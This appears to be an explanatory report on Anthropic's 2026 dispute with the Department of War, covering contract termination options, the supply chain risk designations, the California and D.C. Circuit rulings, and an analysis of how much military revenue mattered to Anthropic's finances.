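| Termination for cause | The government ends a contract because the company broke it | A breach | Depends on the agreement's own terms |
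| Exclusion as a supply chain risk | The department bars a supplier from certain systems and contracts | A risk of sabotage or similar interference that milder measures would not address | Doubtful, because the statutes concern procurement |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | The government orders a company to supply it | A national defence need | It would have kept Anthropic working |

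Under the standard clauses, when the government ends a contract for convenience, it pays the company for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the company expected on the rest. If Anthropic had finished two of four milestones, it would have kept the payment for those two and perhaps recovered some costs on the third. Termination for cause is harsher, since the government generally pays only for what it has accepted and the company's record suffers. The government has not publicly accused Anthropic of breaking the 2025 agreement, and refusing new terms does not breach an existing agreement. Termination for convenience was therefore the obvious way to end it early.

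In its April brief, Anthropic listed the ordinary tools available to the Pentagon. Besides the two kinds of termination, an agency can order work to stop, direct changes within a contract's general scope, or agree with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. It can also decline to award new contracts to a company it does not consider "responsible". All of these come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the clauses on termination, changes and stopping work would have applied to the 2025 agreement only if the parties had included them. CDAO probably secured some right to terminate, because an agency testing unproven technology would want one.

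The same tools would have worked better on the contracts through which Palantir and other companies supplied Claude, at least where those were ordinary procurement contracts.

The department did not try debarment, a more drastic ordinary remedy that excludes a company from new federal contracts for a period. Before debarring a company, agencies must give it notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic's lawyers quoted an older D.C. Circuit decision under which agencies may debar a company to protect the government's interests but not "for the purpose of punishment".

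The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other work. It is much less certain that the act could also have stripped the usage policy from a product. Hegseth never used the act, so no court had to decide that question.

### The ban and the boycott

In a post on the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology and said the government would not do business with the company again. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase out the technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

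Hegseth's post about an hour later went further by declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from hosting Claude for a bank, and a catering company that fed soldiers from using Claude to write its menus. Hegseth also directed the department to designate Anthropic, and said that the company would keep serving the department for up to six months and that his decision was "final".

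No statute allowed the order against contractors, as the government later conceded in court. But in March its lawyer refused to agree to an injunction against it, and Hegseth had still not withdrawn the order when Judge Lin ruled in August.

Other agencies acted at once. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, blocked Claude the same day. The State Department told staff in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub", and gave the president's order as the reason. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders, one of the ordinary tools described above. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned the 2025 agreement in his post.

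### The two designations

The formal papers came after Hegseth's post. Michael's memorandum on the risk was dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed both determinations on 3 March. The only earlier supporting document the government produced was a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth first made the threat. Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Hegseth later cited.

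One designation rests on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2010. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

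The other rests on section 4713 of title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The section covers software and information technology services more broadly. According to Anthropic's brief, Congress had in mind Kaspersky, a Russian security software company, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier use of section 4713, and of only one use of the wider act, against a Swiss company that the Kremlin had praised.

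Section 4713 normally gives the supplier more protection. Two senior officials, one for acquisition and one for information technology, must jointly recommend the step. The supplier then sees the recommendation and has 30 days to respond before the secretary decides. An exception lets the secretary act first if "an urgent national security interest" requires it. Hegseth invoked the exception in a single sentence without giving reasons, and Anthropic did not see it until 19 March, ten days after it sued. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with his order that the military keep using Claude for up to six months, although suddenly switching it off in the middle of a war would also have been dangerous.

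Probably neither designation could have ended the 2025 agreement by itself, because both laws authorise "covered procurement actions" and a prototype other transaction agreement is not legally a procurement contract. Judge Lin did not need to consider the point. It may not have mattered in practice, because the department had just declared Anthropic a danger and was very unlikely to give it more prototype work.

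The department's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days. Judge Lin dates the memorandum 5 March. Anthropic's brief dates it 6 March, and so does the D.C. Circuit's opinion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Either date puts the deadline at the start of September. The memorandum also removed Anthropic from the department's lists of approved products and required contracting officers to write the ban into current and future contracts.

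The Pentagon probably missed that deadline, given the difficulties described in the BBC's October report that it had stopped using Claude. Meanwhile, parts of the government were taking up a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, which the company announced in April and offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed it with White House officials on 17 April, and Judge Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently installing an Anthropic model while the rest was removing the company's models.

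### The cancellation

No public document gives the date the department cancelled the 2025 agreement, the clause it used or the reason it stated. The earliest official confirmation came on 8 April, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote in its *Order* (2026) that the department "has canceled its contracts with Anthropic". Two weeks later, Anthropic told the same court that Hegseth had "cancelled a two-year arrangement" worth up to $200 million.

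Fortune reported the cancellation around the end of February. That report was probably too early, since Hegseth had just told Anthropic to keep providing its services, and Michael was still sending draft contract language on 4 March. The appeals court described the cancellation as a result of the designation. If that is right, the cancellation happened between 3 March and 8 April.

The judges also wrote that "the impetus" for the designation was Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses. The refusal explains why the department acted, but it is not a legal ground for ending a contract. Termination for convenience seems most likely, because it requires no breach.

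In the California case, however, the government argued that the harm to Anthropic was limited, partly because nobody had yet terminated its federal contracts. Judge Lin did not dispute this, but attributed it to her injunction, which had restored the situation as it stood before 27 February. The government may have meant contracts with other agencies, or the department may have reversed the cancellation, at least on paper, after the injunction. But Anthropic's brief, filed almost four weeks after the injunction, still described the agreement as cancelled. As a party to the agreement, Anthropic should have known, so the cancellation very probably did happen, though its later legal status is less certain.

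### Judge Lin's rulings

Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the government from carrying out Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. It left the government free to take any lawful step it could have taken on 27 February. The department did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

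Her judgment of 27 August rests mainly on findings that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no fair hearing, and broken the law that Hegseth invoked.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Judge Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had written of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The department had long accepted the two restrictions without treating them as a danger, and nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, not for its private refusal.

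The ultimatum is the best evidence against Judge Lin's view on this point. Hegseth tied the threat to whether Anthropic signed, which suggests that a company that refused without speaking publicly might have been treated the same way. Judge Lin answered that the government had undermined this defence itself by telling her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Signing would therefore not have removed the supposed risk. She also thought the scale of the response was evidence against the government, because a ban at agencies with no military role and a boycott by private companies did nothing to protect a weapons system.

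On the question of a hearing, she applied the rule that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to reply before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. The D.C. Circuit had applied the same rule nine days earlier to Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to models the military had installed. Michael repeated the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in a declaration of 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates.

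The government's case was weakest on section 3252. Judge Lin held that the law is about covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. Even if she had been wrong, Hegseth had skipped required steps. He stated that no milder measure would be enough, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees also left out the required discussion of alternatives. The department's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

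Judge Lin ruled for the government on some points, finding that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers and that several agencies had taken no action or only interim steps. But she found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the section 3252 designation struck down, and she refused to delay the injunction for seven days. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

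### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

On 8 April three judges of the appeals court in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they heard the case. They found that suspending it would harm the government more than leaving it in place would harm Anthropic. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

The judges regarded Anthropic's losses as mainly financial. They quoted Amodei's public assurance that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and noted signs that the dispute had helped the company, including his remark to staff that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes". They weighed this "relatively contained risk" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI in the middle of a war. Because they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, they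 expedited the case. Anthropic maintained that the principles at stake affected every federal contractor whose views the government disliked (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These remarks apply to every large language model, so they justify excluding Anthropic in particular only together with the government's other argument, that it no longer trusted the company.

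Anthropic also asked the department to reconsider. The department answered by 4 June, evidently with a refusal, and Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

The court rejected both on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk the statute covers. They found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution. They also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters reported that the majority held it was reasonable to designate a company that would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that Katsas called the prospect of AI models shutting down during an operation "deeply sobering".

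Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not fit the act's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that it did, but this must be a slip, since that would put her on the majority's side.

The two courts reached different conclusions partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", and Judge Lin's reading depends on that word. The passages of section 4713 that Anthropic quoted to the appeals court omit the word and end with a looser phrase, "or otherwise manipulate". The majority seems to have read section 4713, the newer law, as requiring no hostile motive, since Anthropic now complains that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

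The constitutional claims were nearly identical, so wording cannot explain the whole disagreement. Judge Lin examined the government's stated fears and found them baseless, while the majority gave much more weight to the secretary's judgment of the risk. Judge Lin's account of the facts seems more persuasive to us because it addresses what Anthropic could actually do to an installed model. The majority's worry makes more sense for future versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train, but the department tests each version and decides whether to install it.

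The decision also drew criticism from companies that sell to the government. The trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of where they stand. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but any company that negotiates limits on the use of its products has reason to share the concern.

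In its 13 October petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Judge Lin's ruling, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, Bot Mutiny reported. The company also warned that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse predicts that the full court will step in because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant very few requests for rehearing.

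In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction was on hold in August, at both sides' request, pending a ruling by the D.C. Circuit. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

### Could a ruling restore the agreement?

Anthropic never asked a court to make the Pentagon work with it. Its lawyers wrote that if the two sides cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". Judge Lin made clear in August that the government could still lawfully end its contracts with the company.

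The word "lawfully" does set a limit. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government may not usually end a contractor's work in retaliation for protected speech, so even a termination for convenience can be illegal if the motive was retaliation. If the department cancelled the 2025 agreement only to carry out Hegseth's post, Judge Lin's reasoning implies that the cancellation was unlawful. But the department could cancel again for the ordinary commercial reason that Anthropic will not accept its terms.

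The California judgment also does not by itself let Anthropic return to Pentagon contracts, because the section 4713 designation still bars it from them. If the full D.C. Circuit strikes down that designation too, Anthropic could compete for defence work again, and contractors could use Claude in work for the department if their contracts allowed it. The 2025 agreement would at most be formally back in force. CDAO would have no duty to order anything more under it, and even the longer of the two reported terms ends in July 2027.

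Anthropic could instead sue for breach of contract, a remedy the government's lawyers mentioned. It could recover payment for finished work and perhaps the costs of stopping. Based on the known figures, the claim would be worth about $2 million at most, unless the contract's unpublished text provided for more.

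## Why military revenue mattered to Anthropic

In March 2026 Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the California court that the government's actions could leave the company unable to train its next generation of models. A claim for $2 million, by contrast, would hardly matter to a company with operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025.

When the dispute began, developing frontier AI cost more than Anthropic earned, though this quickly became less true. The money the Pentagon committed under the 2025 agreement never covered a meaningful share of that cost, and all of Anthropic's government business together probably came to only a few percent of its revenue. The lost revenue alone is therefore a weak reason to think the dispute endangered Claude's development. Rao made a better argument, about how other customers and investors would react.

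### What it costs to develop Claude

An AI company has to pay for computing power to train a model before it can sell it. It then pays for inference, which means running the model for users, and that cost grows with sales. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of Rao's declaration, in which he said Anthropic had spent over $10 billion on training and inference. Its revenue since it began selling Claude had passed $5 billion, and it had raised more than $60 billion from investors.

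Rao's revenue total, "exceeding" $5 billion, was accurate but seems to have been out of date already. Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 alone and another $4.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, so by early March the total was probably well above $5 billion. The judge could have concluded that Anthropic depended more heavily on investors than it did by then.

Better figures became available when Anthropic prepared to list its shares. Compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, which Dina (2026) relays in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The unaudited quarterly figures for 2026 come from the amended prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals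 minus the second quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $0.4 billion | $2.98 billion loss |
| 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | $8.06 billion loss |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

Operating losses are the right measure here. The net losses used in headlines were far larger, at $42 billion for 2025 and $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge, not money spent on developing Claude. Anthropic had borrowed money under notes that could later turn into shares, and as the estimated value of the shares rose, it had to record a larger liability. This accounted for about $34 billion of the 2025 loss and $72.4 billion of the half-year loss, according to *Anthropic's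 S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

So the first premise holds for 2025 and for the months of the contract dispute. Anthropic spent well over twice what it earned in 2025 and ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, it told investors in the summer of 2025 not to expect a full-year profit before 2028.

By the middle of 2026 the premise was doubtful. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, and over the first half its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and a noncash $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion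 that quarter.

Anthropic still warned investors that it expected its losses to continue, and its spending commitments make that believable. By early November it had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. To meet those obligations, Anthropic needed either very fast growth or investors willing to cover the gap, so Rao had reason to worry about both.

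### The Pentagon's share

The contract had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if CDAO had ordered the maximum and spread it evenly. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected $18 billion in revenue in 2026, so the contract would have supplied at most about 0.6% of that year's total.

Some press accounts gave 1.4% instead. They divided $200 million by $14 billion, the run-rate revenue that Anthropic announced in February 2026. But the $200 million was the maximum over two years, while run-rate revenue is an estimate for a single year. Spreading the $200 million evenly over the two years gives 0.7%.

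Companies usually calculate run-rate revenue by scaling up their recent revenue to a full year, though some use recent bookings. Augment Pulse notes that no accounting standard defines it. When sales are growing fast, run-rate revenue is far above the past year's revenue and may be far below the next year's. Anthropic's had passed $9 billion by January 2026, about twice its revenue for 2025.

The table gives several versions of the comparison, including two based on the forecasts that Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the court.

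| Government revenue | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $2.0 million, the known commitment under the agreement | 2025 revenue, $4.6 billion | 0.04% |
| $100 million, one year of the ceiling | 2025 revenue, $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| $100 million, one year of the ceiling | Projected 2026 revenue, $18 billion | 0.6% |
| $75 million, nine months of the ceiling | Actual revenue to September 2026, $33.2 billion | 0.2% |
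| $150 million a year, existing and expected Pentagon contracts | February 2026 run-rate, $14 billion | 1.1% |
| $500 million a year, expected public-sector business | Projected 2026 revenue, $18 billion | 2.8% |

The agreement would have looked most valuable when Anthropic signed it. The company's revenue run-rate was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, so a year at the full ceiling would have added $100 million, or 2.5%. This was a good contract for a company of that size, but it would not have paid for much development. At the 2025 rate of spending, $100 million covered about three days of operating expenses, and some of the money would have gone toward serving the Pentagon.

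A year later, these sums were small relative to Anthropic's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in about $184 million a day, enough to match the contract's $200 million ceiling in 26 hours and CDAO's known commitment of $2 million in about 16 minutes. A $2 million pilot would have made CDAO one of more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in over $1 million in the previous 12 months. About 250 of those customers had brought in over $10 million.

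Ramasamy's forecasts come closer to supporting the second premise. The Standard reported that he expected public-sector customers to bring in more than half a billion dollars of annual recurring revenue in 2026, and the business to grow to "multiple billions" over five years. The public-sector run-rate had also grown fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026. Growth that fast in one month probably reflects a few large deals on a small base, so it is a poor guide to the next five years. Still, these forecasts are the best financial reason for wanting military work, because companies decide which markets to enter based on how large those markets might become.

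Half a billion dollars is still small compared with other factors in Anthropic's 2026 revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

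### Rao's estimates

In his declaration, Rao gave three estimates, which press reports often ran together. They depend on how customers understood the government's orders.

On a narrow reading, the orders banned Claude only in work for the Department of War, which Rao's team estimated put "hundreds of millions" of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. Direct sales can account for only part of that. Ramasamy's $150 million a year covered existing and expected Pentagon contracts, and Rao probably also counted contractors' own use of Claude on defence projects, such as a missile maker's engineers writing test software with it. Neither man published separate figures for Anthropic's direct sales and its sales through Palantir and other companies.

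On the broadest reading, a company could lose its federal contracts for doing any business with Anthropic. Rao thought defence contractors and others who depended financially on the department were the most likely to take this view. He estimated that Anthropic's revenue from those customers could fall by 50% to 100%. The published passages don't include how much they were paying, so the percentage can't be converted into dollars. The loss also depends on whether Rao counted every big manufacturer and consultancy with a Pentagon contract, which could make it several times larger.

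The last estimate covered the whole business, and Rao adjusted it for how likely each customer was to take the broadest view. For example, if customers paying $10 billion a year held federal contracts and his team expected to lose a quarter of that revenue, the estimated loss would be $2.5 billion, although nobody could know in advance which customers would leave. Rao himself estimated that 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been 11% of the $18 billion projection.

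Only the last estimate is large enough to threaten Anthropic's development work, and it mostly concerns customers with no military business. Rao added that the damage could compound, because investors withdraw from a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid one that seems to be struggling to raise money. Anthropic also bought compute through long-term financing, which it could get only if lenders and suppliers believed it would pay them. If investors stopped investing, he said, Anthropic could not train its next models, and the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse".

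The reasoning is sound, but Rao had an incentive to make the danger look large, because Anthropic was seeking an emergency injunction and had to show harm that money could not later repair. Amodei and Rao each emphasised what suited his audience, but their statements are compatible. Amodei's public assurance that most customers were unaffected was about whom the designation legally covered, while Rao's warning was about whom it might frighten.

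Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that many defence contractors had begun looking for ways to end their reliance on Claude, but she described the loss of billions as something Anthropic "fears".

### What customers did

The government's orders were fully in force for only four weeks before Judge Lin's injunction. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, described the early damage to the court:

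- the partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work took with it more than $100 million of expected future business;
- talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total were disrupted;
- another customer paused a $15 million contract;
- a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon.

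These add up to about $300 million, though Anthropic had definitely lost little of this by then, since disrupted negotiations could resume and expected business might never have arrived anyway. The list is still good evidence for Rao's main point, because it includes banks and the Food and Drug Administration, which don't work on weapons. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. Trade associations told Judge Lin that some of their members had seen contracts terminated and would have to re-engineer products to keep their military work.

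The big cloud companies' decisions mattered most because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also do business with the military. If they had obeyed Hegseth's order to stop dealing with Anthropic, the company could have lost access to customers worth about $16 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

A literal boycott would also have cut Anthropic off from much of its compute. In May 2026, Anthropic described Amazon Web Services as its "primary cloud provider and training partner", and it has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. The boycott could therefore have stopped the development of Claude within months. The original argument holds only in this form, which does not depend on military revenue.

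The cloud companies did not go along with the boycott. Inc.'s *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) quotes Microsoft and Google saying in early March that they could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. By then the formal notice had arrived, and it was much narrower than Hegseth's post. The cloud companies' example could somewhat reassure other companies, since few had more federal business to lose.

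Anthropic's revenue then grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. In the first half of July, it passed the $18 billion once projected for all of 2026. Growth that fast could easily obscure losses of a few hundred million dollars, and it probably does obscure some. The designation upheld in Washington remained in force throughout, and the Pentagon eventually stopped using Claude, which is roughly the narrow case Rao described.

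Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, blames the slower growth in the third quarter on some unpopular Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data. Price cuts also played a part. These causes are likelier than a delayed effect of the dispute.

Rao's multibillion-dollar estimate may still have been right. It assumed that the bans would stay in force and that many customers would read them broadly, which the injunction prevented. The later figures are evidence against the idea that the dispute alone would drive ordinary customers away, since they bought much more Claude despite four weeks of presidential threats and months of litigation.

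### What investors did

Over the weekend after the two posts, a major investor told Rao that the department had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Another investor sent him a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction". If the spiral he feared had begun, it should have shown up in Anthropic's next attempt to raise money.

That came in May 2026, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than it had raised in total before his declaration. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line.

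The stock market listing also went well. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, set out a plan for the company to sell about 801 million new shares and existing holders another 24 million, at $70 to $78 each. The final price and the number of shares sold were both higher. Investors bought the shares while the designation was still in force, less than two months after the appeals court's decision.

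They had also read about the risk in the prospectus, where Anthropic warned that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported similar warnings about lost revenue and disrupted business. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely the harm is. But they do show that in October Anthropic was still worried about its reputation and other customers, as Rao had been in March.

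The government can also hurt Anthropic's sales to other customers. In June 2026 the company suspended access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks because US authorities raised national security concerns. A good relationship with the government may therefore be worth much more to Anthropic than the revenue from government contracts.

### Other reasons for wanting the work

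The money was so small that Anthropic must have had other reasons for seeking military customers, including credibility. A bank that cannot easily test how well an AI supplier protects secrets can see that the Pentagon has cleared the supplier for classified work. Ramasamy described the reverse effect, telling the court that the designation damaged Anthropic's reputation as "a trusted partner" and had a "real but incalculable effect" on sales outside government.

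Official approval was probably worth more to Anthropic in 2025, when it was a much smaller company, than in 2026. The financial technology customer's reaction shows that some buyers care what the Pentagon thinks. But most of Anthropic's growth came after the government had publicly called it a security risk, so official approval cannot have been essential to its sales.

Military work also gave Anthropic some influence over how the armed forces use AI. A supplier can negotiate limits, explain where its model fails and help to write the tests. Anthropic had used that position to keep its two restrictions in the terms for military users until the department demanded their removal. But such influence lasts only while the customer wants the product more than it minds the conditions. Anthropic could have remained a supplier by accepting the "any lawful use" clause, but it would have given up the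 limits it cared about most. It refused, which left the work to companies that had accepted the clause. It is too early to tell which choice does more to restrain military AI, because that depends on how much those companies can win through amendments like OpenAI's.

Anthropic most often cites national security as its reason. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that December, said AI companies had a responsibility to "put America's national security first". Just after Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic said that it had supported American troops since June 2024 and had "every intention of continuing to do so". Defence suppliers routinely say such things, so what the company was willing to pay for is better evidence of its motives.

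Anthropic did accept some costs. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean entities, turning away paying customers. It had spent years adapting Claude for government use, including as Claude Gov, as Sriram noted in a Reuters summary of the complaint. After the designation, when it could expect little military revenue, it committed substantial resources to securing critical software with its Mythos model, at no charge to national security customers.

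Commercial motives could explain some of this. Free security work might repair relations with the government and lead to sales later, and Claude Gov was a product Anthropic hoped to sell. The ban on Chinese-owned customers is harder to explain that way, unless Anthropic expected it to win favour in Washington.

Anthropic was still losing money when it refused Hegseth's ultimatum in February 2026, and that refusal is the clearest evidence of how much military revenue mattered to it. Its leaders may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out his threat or expected to win in court, but they cannot have thought that Claude's future depended on the Pentagon's payments.
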